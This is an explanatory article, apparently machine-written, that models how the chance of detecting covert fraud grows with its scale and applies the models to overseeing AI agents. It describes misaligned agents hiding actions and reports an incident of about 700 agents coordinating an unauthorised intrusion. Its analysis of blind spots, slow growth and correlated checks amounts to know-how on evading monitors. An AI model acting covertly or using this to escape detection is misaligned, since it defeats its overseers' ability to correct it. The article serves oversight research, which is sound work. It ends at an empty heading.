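# How the odds of detection grow with the size of covert activity, and what this implies for concealed AI misbehaviour

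## What does it mean for detection odds to grow with scale?

People who hide wrongdoing risk being discovered, and the risk depends on how much they do, how long they continue, and how many people and records are involved. Economists, auditors and criminologists have studied this relationship mainly through fraud, because investigators can usually work out from the accounts how much went missing and when. The relationship now also matters to people who oversee AI systems, some of which act for hours or days with little supervision.

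Many people believe that large secrets come out. Hagen (2022), in the philosophical critique *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, traces the belief back as far as Machiavelli and notes how often people say "someone would have talked". The best-known attempt to put numbers on it is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), in which the physicist David Robert Grimes calculated that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would fail within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands in less than five years. His reasoning, repeated in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), is that every participant has a minuscule chance of giving the secret away in each period, and with enough participants these chances add up. Oxford University's press summary of the work, *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), said that large groups "will very quickly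 give themselves away".

People just as often observe that some enormous frauds lasted many years, and a few lasted decades. The financier Bernard Madoff ran the largest Ponzi scheme on record, worth about $60 billion. *Ponzi Schemes*, a guide from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, recounts how a portfolio manager named Harry Markopolos sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission eight pages listing the warning signs and giving a mathematical proof of fraud in May 2000. He sent evidence again in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. The fraud ended only in 2008, when the stock market fell, investors asked for their money back, and Madoff ran out of cash and surrendered.

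The belief that large secrets tend to come out is consistent with cases like Madoff's. That belief is about how likely a secret of a given size is to come out within a given time. Madoff's case is picked in hindsight because the fraud took an enormous sum, and frauds that took enormous sums had nearly always lasted a long time. A fraud's total is its average monthly take multiplied by the number of months it ran, so a list of the largest totals will consist mostly of long-lasting frauds, whatever their odds of detection were at the start.

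Suppose 1,000 embezzlers each take $50,000 a month and face a 5% chance of discovery every month. About half are caught by the fourteenth month. After ten years, about two are still undetected, and each has taken $6 million. When those two are finally caught, they will make the newspapers, and readers who know only those cases will conclude that big thefts are safe, although all 1,000 thieves ran the same monthly risk.

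Two senses of "large" are also being confused. Grimes counted the people involved, whereas Madoff's fraud was large in dollars, which a fraud can be with few people in on it. Even on Grimes's own figures, a secret shared by a few thousand people might hold for years or decades, so "very quickly" is too strong.

Hagen raises two further objections, both from the philosopher David Coady. First, nobody can list the secrets that people have kept successfully, so nobody can work out what fraction of secrets get out. Second, many schemes need secrecy only for a while, so a scheme exposed after it has achieved its aim has not failed. The second objection is more troubling for anyone whose job is to prevent harm, because they then have to ask how much of an activity happens before it is exposed, rather than whether it is exposed.

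### The terms

A café cashier who pockets money from the till can serve to illustrate all the basic terms.

*Covert activity* is wrongdoing that the wrongdoer takes steps to hide from people entitled to stop it. A cashier who takes $20 and hides the shortfall from the owner is acting covertly, unlike one who grabs the money and runs out of the door. Most workplace fraud is covert. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of cases from 143 countries and territories, only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment.

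*Scale* is how much the wrongdoer does per unit of time: $20 a day from the till, as against $200 a day. It does not mean the total. A cashier who takes $20 a day for ten years ends up with more than one who takes $200 a day for a month, but the second is operating at ten times the scale. ACFE uses the word "velocity" for nearly the same thing and puts the typical figure at $9,400 a month, with a wide spread: $1,200 a month for frauds at the cash register and $41,700 for falsified financial statements. (These last two numbers are simply the median loss divided by the median length, so they describe a typical case only roughly.)

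*Duration* is the time from the start of the activity to its discovery. If the cashier begins in March and the owner finds out in September, the duration is six months. Discovery here means that someone with the authority to stop the activity has recognised it. A customer's suspicion is not enough. The Madoff case suggests that a correct and detailed letter to a regulator is not enough either if the regulator does not act on it.

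A *touchpoint* is any person, record or system that the activity passes through and that could reveal it. The cashier's touchpoints include the colleague on the same shift, the till roll and the bank deposit. People are very important touchpoints. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common route, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

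*Scrutiny* is how much checking goes on and how well it is aimed, regardless of the activity's size. A shop owner who counts the till every night applies more scrutiny than one who counts it monthly, but neither count will reveal that coffee beans are missing from the stockroom. Scrutiny has to be separated from scale because the two are easy to confuse in data. If large frauds happen mostly in large firms, and large firms have more auditors, then large frauds may be discovered sooner even though their size didn't help expose them.

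The *hazard* is the chance of discovery in the next period, given that discovery has not yet happened. Suppose the café owner has a 2% chance of noticing the cashier's theft in any given week. The *cumulative detection probability* is the chance of having been discovered by a given time. For this cashier, it reaches about 65% by the end of the first year, even though the hazard stays at 2% a week.

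The claim that detection odds grow with scale is about the hazard. It means that in the coming week, a cashier who takes $200 a day is more likely to be caught than one who takes $20. "Large secrets come out" has no date attached, so it is about cumulative probability. It doesn't work as a claim about size, because any steady hazard above zero brings the cumulative probability close to certainty given enough time, for small secrets as well as large ones.

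### The evidence

Four bodies of evidence bear on this, and each comes from a different sort of wrongdoing.

Occupational fraud is the use of one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. Aggregate data on it come largely from surveys of the people who investigate it. In 2025, ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe one case each and obtained 2,402 usable answers, which included the sum lost, the duration, the number of perpetrators and how the fraud came to light. Such surveys are good for comparing discovered cases but poor for anything that depends on how often fraud occurs. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated in a 21-month window, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who did it. Some 29% of the respondents had handled more than twenty cases in two years, so at least nineteen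 cases from each of them are missing from the data. The survey therefore underrepresents small frauds and omits unsolved ones.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Ponzi schemes* defines a Ponzi scheme as an investment fraud that pays existing investors with funds collected from new ones. Court files and regulators' records on collapsed schemes give start dates, end dates and sums raised, so researchers can compare lifespan with size. But a Ponzi scheme needs a constant flow of new money and tends to collapse when recruitment slows or many investors cash out at once. Its lifespan therefore reflects both how long it escaped notice and how long it stayed solvent, and researchers cannot always separate the two from the data.

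Embezzlement is the theft of money or property by someone the owner entrusted with it. The nearest category in ACFE's survey, asset misappropriation, appears in 90% of the cases. Individual prosecutions are the useful material here because court records can show how much a bookkeeper took each year, who might have noticed and why nobody did, which no survey shows in such detail. But a handful of famous cases is too few to estimate a rate, and they became famous because the thefts went on for so long.

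A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices, share out markets or rig bids. Competition authorities publish the names of a cartel's members and the dates its agreement began and ended. Economists have used those dates to estimate a yearly chance of discovery, the closest any of this evidence comes to measuring a hazard directly. Data on cartels can also be used to test whether those with more members are exposed sooner. Cartels are an imperfect guide to other wrongdoing because authorities often reward the first member to confess, an incentive that few embezzlers have.

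### Why the question arises for AI

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents can delegate tasks to other agents. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, if a company asks an agent to reduce the number of customer complaints and the agent starts deleting them, its behaviour is misaligned. The behaviour becomes covert activity, in the sense used here, if the agent also takes steps to keep the company from finding out.

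A large group of AI agents has already misbehaved together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI's agents, without permission, coordinated an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face over several days. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700.

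An AI's activity can change scale faster than an embezzler's. A human scheme grows when its author works harder or recruits accomplices, who are slow to find and may talk. In ACFE's cases, frauds with three or more perpetrators took a median of $27,000 a month, about six times the $4,600 taken by a lone perpetrator. A single AI model, by contrast, can run as many copies at once. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one Anthropic model, that produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a version of the proof that took dozens of agents 11 days.

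That work was authorised and closely watched, so it isn't evidence about misbehaviour, but it does show how much text many agents can produce. The 1,000 agents wrote about two billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which would take one person something like fifty working years to read at an ordinary speed. Copies of one model may also share its faults. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might compound across many into outcomes that nobody wants. A copy may start with the same inclination as the original, so it might not need persuading as a human accomplice would, who could also refuse.

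Hardware limits this kind of growth. Martin and colleagues found that a single shared machine reached its limit at about 100 agents, and more than half of their runs at that size had to be stopped or restarted because they ran short of memory, disk space or processing power. Running large numbers of agents takes a lot of hardware, and the owners of that hardware check what it costs them.

### What an answer must supply

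An estimate of how far covert AI activity could grow before somebody noticed needs three ingredients.

A claim that detection odds grow with scale is incomplete unless it includes how the hazard, the chance of being caught in a given period, changes with the amount of activity. Suppose a thief who takes $1,000 a month lasts 24 months on average, and so takes $24,000. If the thief starts taking $2,000 a month and the hazard also doubles, the average duration falls to 12 months and the total is still $24,000. If the hazard stays the same, the thief still lasts 24 months and takes $48,000. If the hazard more than doubles, the thief takes less than $24,000. Similarly, if 1,000 AI agents each commit one unauthorised act an hour, the damage before discovery has a natural limit if their 24,000 acts a day are a thousand times as likely to attract notice as 24, but not if they are only slightly more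 likely to.

Estimating the odds of detection also requires some idea of how many cases are never discovered. All four bodies of evidence include only discovered cases, which creates a selection effect, and ACFE concedes that the true extent of fraud "may never be fully measurable". The published durations are a fair guide if undiscovered frauds resemble the discovered ones and have not yet lasted long enough to be caught, but they are too short by an unknown amount if the undiscovered frauds are of a kind that no existing check would detect.

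The argument also needs a reason to think that a pattern found in people holds for machines. Much of the detection in the human record comes from tips by colleagues and by customers who felt cheated, so a setting with few human witnesses might lose the most productive source of discovery. But an AI agent's conduct may be recorded far more fully than a person's. No employer can inspect everything an employee does, whereas in the experiment that Martin and colleagues ran, an automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards. It isn't obvious in advance whether the loss of witnesses or the fuller record would affect detection more.

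## How do small risks of discovery add up?

The effect of losing witnesses or keeping a fuller record depends on how a small chance of discovery per act accumulates over hundreds of acts or many months. The calculations are short, but their results depend heavily on how the chance varies with scale and whether it is the same for every act.

### Counting acts

The economist Gary Becker made the chance of detection a standard quantity in the study of crime. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. If an offence brings in Y, and the offender faces a probability p of conviction and a fine f, the expected benefit is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U is the satisfaction the offender gets from a given income. A government can raise p by spending more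 on police and courts, but it must weigh the cost against the harm this would prevent. In Becker's figures for the United States in 1960, convictions per known offence ranged from about 11% for larceny to 58% for murder.

Becker's p differs between crimes and between people, but it doesn't depend on how much an offender takes or how often. In the formula, a larger Y makes the offence more attractive. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, replied that p and f must both rise with Y, or people would have an incentive to commit larger crimes. He also pointed out that frequent offenders run a greater overall risk than occasional ones, even if p is the same for every offence.

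To see how much greater, suppose that each act has the same chance p of discovery and that the acts are independent, meaning that the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of another. One act escapes notice with probability 1 − p, and n acts all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that somebody discovers at least one of them is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each act has an independent probability p of being discovered, the chance that n acts all go undiscovered is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, the chance of at least one discovery reaches 50% after about 0.69/p acts, which is 69 acts if p is 1% and 693 if p is 0.1%. It reaches 95% after about 3/p acts, or roughly 300 and 3,000. Grimes's estimate for conspiracies uses much the same calculation, with people in place of acts.

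### Counting time

Some risks come with the passage of time rather than with particular acts. A colleague may talk, or a new manager may go through the old accounts. Suppose the hazard is a constant h. Dividing a period t into n short intervals gives a chance of discovery of ht/n in each, so the activity survives them all with probability (1 − ht/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

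e^(−ht)

Engineers use the same formula for the lifetimes of machine parts that don't wear out. NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives the mean lifetime as 1/h and the median as about 0.69/h. For the café cashier who faces a 2% hazard each week, the mean time to discovery is 50 weeks and the median is about 35. The mean is higher because a few such cashiers would go undiscovered for much longer, with about 5% still stealing after 150 weeks.

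In this formula, h is a rate rather than a probability. The difference is negligible for small hazards, since a rate of 2% a week gives a 1.98% chance of discovery within the week. It matters for large hazards because a rate can exceed 1, which a probability cannot. A hazard of 5 a month means that discovery takes about six days on average.

### Letting the hazard depend on scale

Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, supplied what Becker had left out. In Davis's model, an offender who commits crimes at a faster rate can expect a shorter time until detection. A simple way to write this down is

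h = h₀ + k·rᵇ

Here r is the scale, such as dollars taken per month. The baseline h₀ is the part of the hazard that does not depend on scale. The constant k sets how visible the activity is at a given scale, and b is the *scaling exponent*, the power to which scale is raised. Doubling the scale doubles the scale-dependent part of the hazard if b is 1, quadruples it if b is 2, and raises it by only 41% if b is 0.5.

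Splitting the hazard in two fits what economists know about cartels. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) notes that customers expose some cartels by complaining about prices, while others are exposed by internal whistleblowers, whose decision to talk need not depend on the price.

An activity that continues at scale r lasts 1/h months on average before discovery, so its expected total is r/h. Treating the hazard h as an interest rate gives the same answer. A thief gets the money planned for t months from now only if the scheme survives until then, which has probability e^(−ht), and an interest rate of h reduces the value of future income by the same factor. A permanent income of r at that rate is worth r/h. Davis accordingly discounts criminal income at a rate that varies with the rate of offending.

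Written out in full, the expected total is r/(h₀ + k·rᵇ). Whether it rises or falls as r increases depends on the sign of

h₀ + k(1 − b)·rᵇ

If b is below 1, both terms are positive, so a larger scheme always expects to take more in total. If b is exactly 1, only h₀ remains. The total still rises with scale, but it levels off towards a ceiling of 1/k. If b is above 1, the second term is negative and eventually outweighs the first, so the total has a maximum. It occurs where

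rᵇ = h₀/(k(b − 1))

At that point k·rᵇ equals h₀/(b − 1). Adding the baseline gives a hazard of h₀·b/(b − 1), which is twice the baseline when b is 2 and three times when b is 1.5.

The table uses invented numbers to show how strongly the results depend on b. The baseline hazard is 2% a month, and k is set so that taking $10,000 a month adds another two percentage points. Each cell gives the expected total and the mean duration.

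| Scale (per month) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $83,000 in 33 months | $100,000 in 40 months | $118,000 in 47 months |
| $10,000 | $250,000 in 25 months | $250,000 in 25 months | $250,000 in 25 months |
| $40,000 | $667,000 in 17 months | $400,000 in 10 months | $118,000 in 3 months |
| $160,000 | $1,600,000 in 10 months | $471,000 in 3 months | $31,000 in 6 days |

Larger schemes end sooner in every column, but the last column is the only one where they ever take less in total. Evidence that investigators catch large frauds faster than small ones therefore shows that b is above zero, but not that size limits the damage, which requires b to be at least 1.

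An overseer who believes that b is below 1 can't count on growth to expose a scheme before it does more harm. A direct limit on scale, such as a cap on what one account can pay out in a month, can contain that harm when detection alone will not. If b is 1, the ceiling of 1/k holds however fast the activity runs, and doubling k halves the ceiling.

If b is above 1, schemes of moderate size cause the greatest expected loss, because very large ones end quickly. When b is 2, the greatest expected loss is 1/(2√(h₀k)). To halve it, an overseer has to double both h₀ and k, or quadruple one of them.

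The baseline matters most for small schemes. If h₀ were zero and b were 2, the expected total would grow without limit as the scale shrank, but the time needed to take it would grow even faster. With the table's value of k and no baseline, a thief taking $1,000 a month would expect to take $5 million over more than 400 years. A check that responds only to size is therefore unlikely to catch a small thief within a human career. Protection has to come from methods that work regardless of size, such as tips and random audits.

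### Where the exponent comes from

If each act carries an independent risk of discovery, the exponent is 1. When that risk is p and the wrongdoer commits r acts a month, the hazard is about p·r, so k is p and there is no baseline. The expected number of acts before discovery is 1/p, however fast the wrongdoer acts. Someone who commits 1,000 acts a day instead of one gets caught about 1,000 times sooner on average, after the same number of acts.

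The exponent b can also depend on what one counts. Suppose an auditor picks one invoice in every hundred at random. Making false invoices ten times larger doesn't make them more likely to be picked, so b is 1 for the number of invoices and 0 for the money. If the auditor instead picks invoices with a probability proportional to their value, b becomes 1 for the money too. Stigler saw that under the per-act formula alone, a criminal does better to commit rare, very large crimes than frequent small ones. He added that precautions and detection effort both grow with the sum at stake, which is why Fort Knox is harder to get into than a liquor store.

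Exponents above 1 arise when wrongdoing is hidden in ordinary fluctuations. Say a café's daily takings vary by about $100 around a known average, and a cashier steals $20 a day. After n days the missing money comes to $20n, while the random variation comes to about $100√n, because high and low days partly cancel out. The shortfall reaches three times the random variation after 225 days, when $4,500 is missing. If the cashier steals $40 a day, it reaches that level after about 56 days, when about $2,250 is missing. Doubling the daily theft cuts the time to a quarter, so the exponent is 2.

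Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, analysed a more careful version of this problem. An account holder sees only her balance, which fluctuates at random, and doesn't know whether a thief is at work. She can shut out any thief at a fixed cost, so it makes sense to wait until she is sufficiently sure that there is one. If there is a thief who steals at the rate she expects, her estimate of the probability of theft drifts upwards at a speed proportional to the square of that rate.

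The same pattern holds more widely. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of methods for spotting a change in a stream of data, the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms depends on a measure of how much the change alters the data. For a steady loss hidden in noise that follows a bell curve, that measure is proportional to the square of the loss.

The risk of discovery in the café isn't constant, because evidence takes time to build up. The exponent of 2 therefore describes how the average time to discovery shortens, but is a poor guide to the risk on any given day. The calculation also depends on the owner knowing what honest takings look like. If the theft began on the day the café opened, the average takings already reflect it.

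The constant k depends on the surroundings. *Wealth or Stealth?* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) models insider trading with a probability of prosecution of 1 − e^(−λ), where the hazard λ rises with the size of the insider's trade and falls as the number of ordinary traders grows. In one version, the regulator opens an investigation when buying and selling are unusually out of balance, and the hazard depends on the size of the trade divided by the square root of the number of ordinary traders. More ordinary traders therefore lower k without changing b. An overseer who measures k in a quiet system will overestimate it for a busy one.

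To prove their results, Ma and colleagues also assume that λ is convex, meaning that it rises at least in proportion to the size of the trade. They call this assumption "nonrestrictive", but for a hazard that follows a power of scale, convexity requires b to be at least 1. This excludes the case in which the expected take always grows with the size of the scheme.

People may also notice changes in scale more than scale itself. Harrington worked out that if a cartel's risk of detection depended only on how high its price was, it would raise the price sharply at the start and then lower it, because the damages it would owe if caught keep growing. Cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine instead began by raising their prices gradually, over many periods. Harrington concluded that the price level is not the main thing that gives cartels away, so he built his model around price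 changes.

This evidence is indirect, since it depends on the assumption that cartels understand their own risks and respond to them sensibly, and Harrington concedes that there is little other evidence. If he is right, a formula based on r alone will understate the risk of a sudden expansion and overstate the risk of a long, steady scheme.

### Blind spots

So far p has been a known number, but in practice an overseer is unsure of it and may have to allow for it being zero. A *blind spot* is a class of activity that existing checks would not reveal however often someone repeated it. If the café owner only counts the till, stealing coffee beans is in a blind spot.

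Suppose an overseer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. Using the average, 0.1%, in the formula overstates the chance of discovery, and the error grows with the number of acts. After 100 acts, the average gives a 9.5% chance, compared with 9.1% under the overseer's actual beliefs. After 1,000 acts, the figures are 63% and 43%. After 5,000, they are more than 99% and just under 50%. The chance under the overseer's beliefs can never exceed 50%, because the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that p is zero.

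The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever p is uncertain. Each extra percentage point of p adds less to the cumulative detection probability than the one before, so the chance that p is above its average doesn't make up for the chance that it is below. With more than one act, discovery is therefore less likely than it would be if p were known to equal its average.

The expected damage is even more sensitive to uncertainty about p, the chance that any one act is discovered. If p is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.02%, the expected number of acts before discovery is 500 in one case and 5,000 in the other, which averages to 2,750. Calculating from the average p of 0.11% would give only about 900. If there is a real blind spot, so that p is zero, the expected number is infinite, and the activity continues until something other than detection ends it.

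A mixture also makes the hazard appear to fall over time. In the example with the blind spot, the first act has a 0.1% chance of discovery. Suppose 1,000 acts then go by undiscovered. This would happen 13.5% of the time if p were 0.2%, and always if p were zero, so the overseer should now put the chance of a blind spot at 88% and the chance that the next act leads to discovery at 0.024%, less than a quarter of what it was. The risk per act has not changed for any individual scheme. The average falls because most of the schemes that the checks could reveal have already been discovered, leaving mainly those that the checks cannot reveal.

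Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe the same illusion in many other fields. For example, the rate at which released convicts return to crime falls with time since release. Vaupel and Yashin reproduce this decline without any individual reforming, using two groups with constant hazards of 6% and 1% per period. If 80% of the convicts start in the high-risk group, the combined hazard begins at 5% and falls towards 1% as members of that group reoffend and leave the pool. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* also discusses populations in which one group is immune, which is mathematically the same as a blind spot. A lower hazard for old frauds than for new ones therefore doesn't by itself show whether fraudsters get better with practice or the most easily detected frauds have already been caught.

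Overseers can learn about a blind spot faster by planting harmless test cases and counting how many the checks catch than by waiting for a discovery. If p is 0.2%, there is a 95% chance that the checks will catch at least one of 1,500 test cases, so catching none would be strong evidence that p is lower than that. But such tests only cover the kinds of activity overseers thought of planting, and a blind spot may well be something nobody has thought of.

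### When one discovery leads to others

The formula for independent acts gives the chance that at least one act comes to light, not how many do. With 1,000 acts and a p of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one discovery, but on average the checks expose only one act and leave 999 hidden.

Discovery often prompts people to look further, so finding one act can make them much more likely to find the others. This is called *correlated detection*. If any discovery sets off an investigation that uncovers everything, the chance of discovery is still 63%, but the expected number of acts exposed rises from 1 to 632. If the investigation finds each remaining act with a probability of one half, the expected number is about 317. Overseers can undo only the harm they find, so a good investigation may help them more than a somewhat higher p.

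Discoveries can also be correlated because the acts share the same check. Suppose all 1,000 acts pass through a single filter that has a 0.1% chance of recognising this kind of act, and it recognises either all of them or none. Each act still has a 0.1% chance of discovery, and the expected number discovered is still 1. But the chance that at least one is discovered is only 0.1%, compared with 63% if discoveries were independent.

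The expected total of r/h also relies on correlated detection, because it assumes that the first discovery stops the whole activity. But a café owner who finds one false entry in the till roll may assume it was a mistake and correct it. If only one discovery in five leads the owner to recognise the scheme, the effective hazard is a fifth of h and the expected total is five times as large.

Catching some wrongdoing can make it easier to catch more. Stigler thought that p rises each time the police catch an offender, because they learn the offender's habits. In Harrington's account of cartels, one case can lead to another. He quotes a description of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division as an agency that follows up leads from unhappy customers, disgruntled employees and "witnesses from ongoing investigations".

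Correlation also affects how strongly a lack of discoveries suggests that there is nothing to find. Suppose that ten schemes, if they existed, would each have an even chance of being discovered within a year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that all ten stay hidden is about one in a thousand, so a year without any discoveries is strong evidence that the ten schemes don't exist. If all ten depend on the same check, that chance is one in two, and a year without discoveries is only weak evidence.

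## Are larger and longer frauds caught sooner?

The ACFE fraud survey is detailed enough to test some of this arithmetic on real cases. Its 2,402 frauds had a median loss of $104,000 and a median duration of 12 months.

ACFE ran the survey online from July to September 2025 and could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. Most respondents (59%) investigate fraud for a single employer, and 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. Respondents could leave questions blank, so each figure is based on a slightly different set of cases. ACFE mostly reports medians because a few very large frauds dominate the averages. The average loss was $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, while a quarter of the frauds cost $22,000 or less.

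### The risk over time

The table groups the frauds by how long they lasted before discovery. The shares and median losses are ACFE's, and the two columns between them are calculated from the shares.

| Time to discovery | Share of frauds | Still undiscovered at the start | Chance of discovery per half-year | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | 100% | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 67% | 34% | $100,000 |
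| 13–18 months | 9% | 44% | 20% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | 35% | 37% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | 22% | 23% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | 13% | 17% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | 9% | 25% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | 5% | – | $1,115,000 |

Out of every 100 frauds, 33 came to light within six months, leaving 67. Another 23, or 34% of those 67, came to light in the next six months. From the third year on, each band covers a full year, so the table gives the half-yearly chance that would produce the year's total if it applied in both halves. In the third year, 9 of the remaining 22 frauds (41%) came to light, which is equivalent to a 23% chance in each half.

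About a third of the frauds still undetected therefore came to light in each of the first two half-years, and between 17% and 37% in each half-year after that. Some of the jumps are probably artefacts. Examiners may well report "two years" for a fraud that lasted 17 or 27 months, which would inflate the 19–24 month band and shrink the bands on either side. Combining the half-years gives a surviving fraud a 56%, 50%, 41%, 31% and 44% chance of discovery in years one to five. Examiners rounding to five years may explain the rise in the fifth.

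So the hazard doesn't clearly rise with age, and if anything it falls. If it had stayed at its first-year level, fewer than 2% of the frauds would have lasted more than five years, but 5% did. Individual frauds needn't have become harder to detect as they aged, because a mixture of the kind Vaupel and Yashin described would produce the same decline.

The table omits frauds that are never discovered, and including them would lower the figures for later years most. If there were 20 such frauds for every 100 in the table, the chance of discovery would fall from 56% to 47% in the first year and from 44% to 14% in the fifth. The fifth-year figure would fall further because only nine of the 100 would still be running by then, alongside all 20 that are never discovered.

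### The monthly take

Losses in the table rise steeply with duration, as they would if every fraud took money at the same rate. If frauds that take money faster are detected sooner, the longest-lasting frauds should have taken the least per month.

Larger and longer frauds aren't caught sooner. Dividing each duration band's median loss by the band's midpoint gives about $13,300 a month for frauds discovered within six months. The figure drops to around $8,000 for those that lasted about two years, then rises to $10,100 in the fourth year and $14,700 in the fifth. ACFE gives no typical length for frauds that lasted more than five years. If they typically lasted seven years, they took about $13,300 a month, and if ten, about $9,300.

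A strong effect of scale would produce a very different pattern. Suppose half of all thieves take $5,000 a month and half take $20,000, and the chance of being caught each month is proportional to the take, at 3% for the first group and 12% for the second. The $20,000 thieves would then account for about three-quarters of the frauds discovered in the first six months, but fewer than 1% of those that lasted over five years. The typical monthly take would therefore fall from $20,000 among the shortest-lasting frauds to $5,000 among the longest-lasting.

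Two flaws in the data should make longer frauds appear to take less per month than short ones. Examiners each described the largest case they had handled, so a short fraud was likely to be included only if it took money quickly. Errors in duration have a similar effect, because understating a fraud's length overstates its monthly take. Even so, the long frauds took about as much per month as the short ones.

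However, growth could be hiding an effect of scale. In *Fraud Power Laws*, Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024) examined 1,173 corrections that companies made between 2005 and 2021 to accounts they had probably misstated on purpose. The largest 20% made up 92% of the total misstated amount. They explain this with a model in which a manager doesn't know whether the people checking the accounts can find fraud. The manager begins with small misstatements, grows more confident each time nobody notices, and misstates more. They report that the data support this "slippery slope".

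They also found that the chance of a misstatement exceeding a large size x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−0.65). A much simpler model than theirs produces a curve of the same kind. If a fraud starts at size 1 and grows as e^(gt), it reaches size x at time ln(x)/g. With a constant hazard h, the chance that it lasts that long is

e^(−h·ln(x)/g) = x^(−h/g)

An exponent of −0.65 would mean that the growth rate is about one and a half times the hazard. In this model, the average size is infinite whenever the growth rate exceeds the hazard, so in reality something else, such as the size of the company, must limit how large frauds get.

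Even moderate growth would distort the comparison of monthly takes. A fraud that began at $5,000 a month and grew by 40% a year would average about $20,000 a month over seven years, which would erase the fourfold gap in the example above. But if larger frauds are more likely to be discovered, a growing fraud should also face a rising hazard, and the hazard in ACFE's table doesn't rise. A mixture of conspicuous and well-hidden frauds could mask that rise too. The survey is therefore consistent with an effect of scale but provides no evidence of one.

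Earlier editions of the survey don't provide any either. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) covered 1,921 cases with a median loss of $145,000. The median loss has since fallen by more than a quarter while the median duration has stayed at 12 months, so smaller thefts did not go undetected for longer. Frauds did become shorter between 2016 and 2026. In 2016 the median duration was 18 months and the median loss was $150,000, or about $8,300 a month, compared with about $8,700 a month in 2026. Since thieves were taking money at much the same rate, the earlier detection suggests better scrutiny or a change in the cases that examiners submitted.

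### Rank and type of fraud

Owners and executives took money fastest, and their frauds lasted longest. The median fraud by an ordinary employee lasted 8 months and cost $6,300 a month. The figures were 14 months and $8,900 for managers, and 23 months and $20,700 for owners and executives.

Fitting the formula h = k·rᵇ, without a baseline, to the employees and the executives would give a scaling exponent of about −0.9. Read as cause and effect, this would mean that a thief could nearly halve the risk of discovery by taking twice as much, which makes no sense. An executive controls more money than a clerk, which raises r, and has more power over the people who might object, which lowers k. Examiners blamed "poor tone at the top" for 20% of the frauds by owners and executives, compared with 7% of all frauds. Because r and k both change with seniority, comparing executives with clerks can't show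 how the risk would change if the same executive took twice as much.

Differences in scrutiny can also create the opposite impression. Frauds in banking and financial services had a median loss of $100,000, close to the overall figure, but a median duration of only 8 months. Their monthly losses were therefore higher and they ended sooner, as they would if faster theft led to earlier discovery. But banks probably check transactions more closely than most employers do, which would shorten frauds of any size.

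Another weakness of the monthly figures is that they depend on duration, since each is a median loss divided by a median duration. If two frauds each take $100,000, one in 5 months and the other in 20, their monthly figures are $20,000 and $5,000, so the shorter fraud has the higher figure by arithmetic alone. This effect can't explain why executives have the highest monthly figure of any rank, because their frauds last longer, which lowers it. But medians for whole groups can't show whether the greediest executives were caught before the others.

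Comparing types of fraud instead of ranks gives a similarly weak result.

| Type of fraud | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified financial statements | 24 months | $41,700 |
| Expense claims | 18 months | $1,900 |
| Billing (such as false invoices) | 14 months | $6,400 |
| Check and payment tampering | 13 months | $8,800 |
| Payroll | 13 months | $4,800 |
| Corruption (such as bribery) | 12 months | $12,500 |
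| Theft of noncash assets | 12 months | $6,300 |
| Skimming (taking cash before anyone records it) | 12 months | $3,800 |
| Cash larceny (taking cash already recorded) | 12 months | $3,800 |
| Cash register (such as false refunds) | 12 months | $1,200 |
| Theft of cash on hand | 9 months | $2,200 |

Expense fraud fits the idea that frauds last longer when they take less per month, since it takes little and usually goes on for a year and a half. But cash register fraud takes even less and lasts only 12 months, the same as corruption, which costs ten times as much per month. Financial statement fraud is at the top of both columns, but its monthly figure is based on the size of the misstatement. ACFE asked for that instead of the loss because the harm from false accounts is spread over many parties and hard to measure. Across the other ten types, the rank correlation between monthly loss and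 duration is about 0.2, where −1 would mean that types with higher monthly losses always ended sooner and 0 would mean no relationship. The number of people involved makes no visible difference to duration either. The median was 12 months both for lone thieves and for groups of three or more, even though the groups took much more per month.

### Other studies

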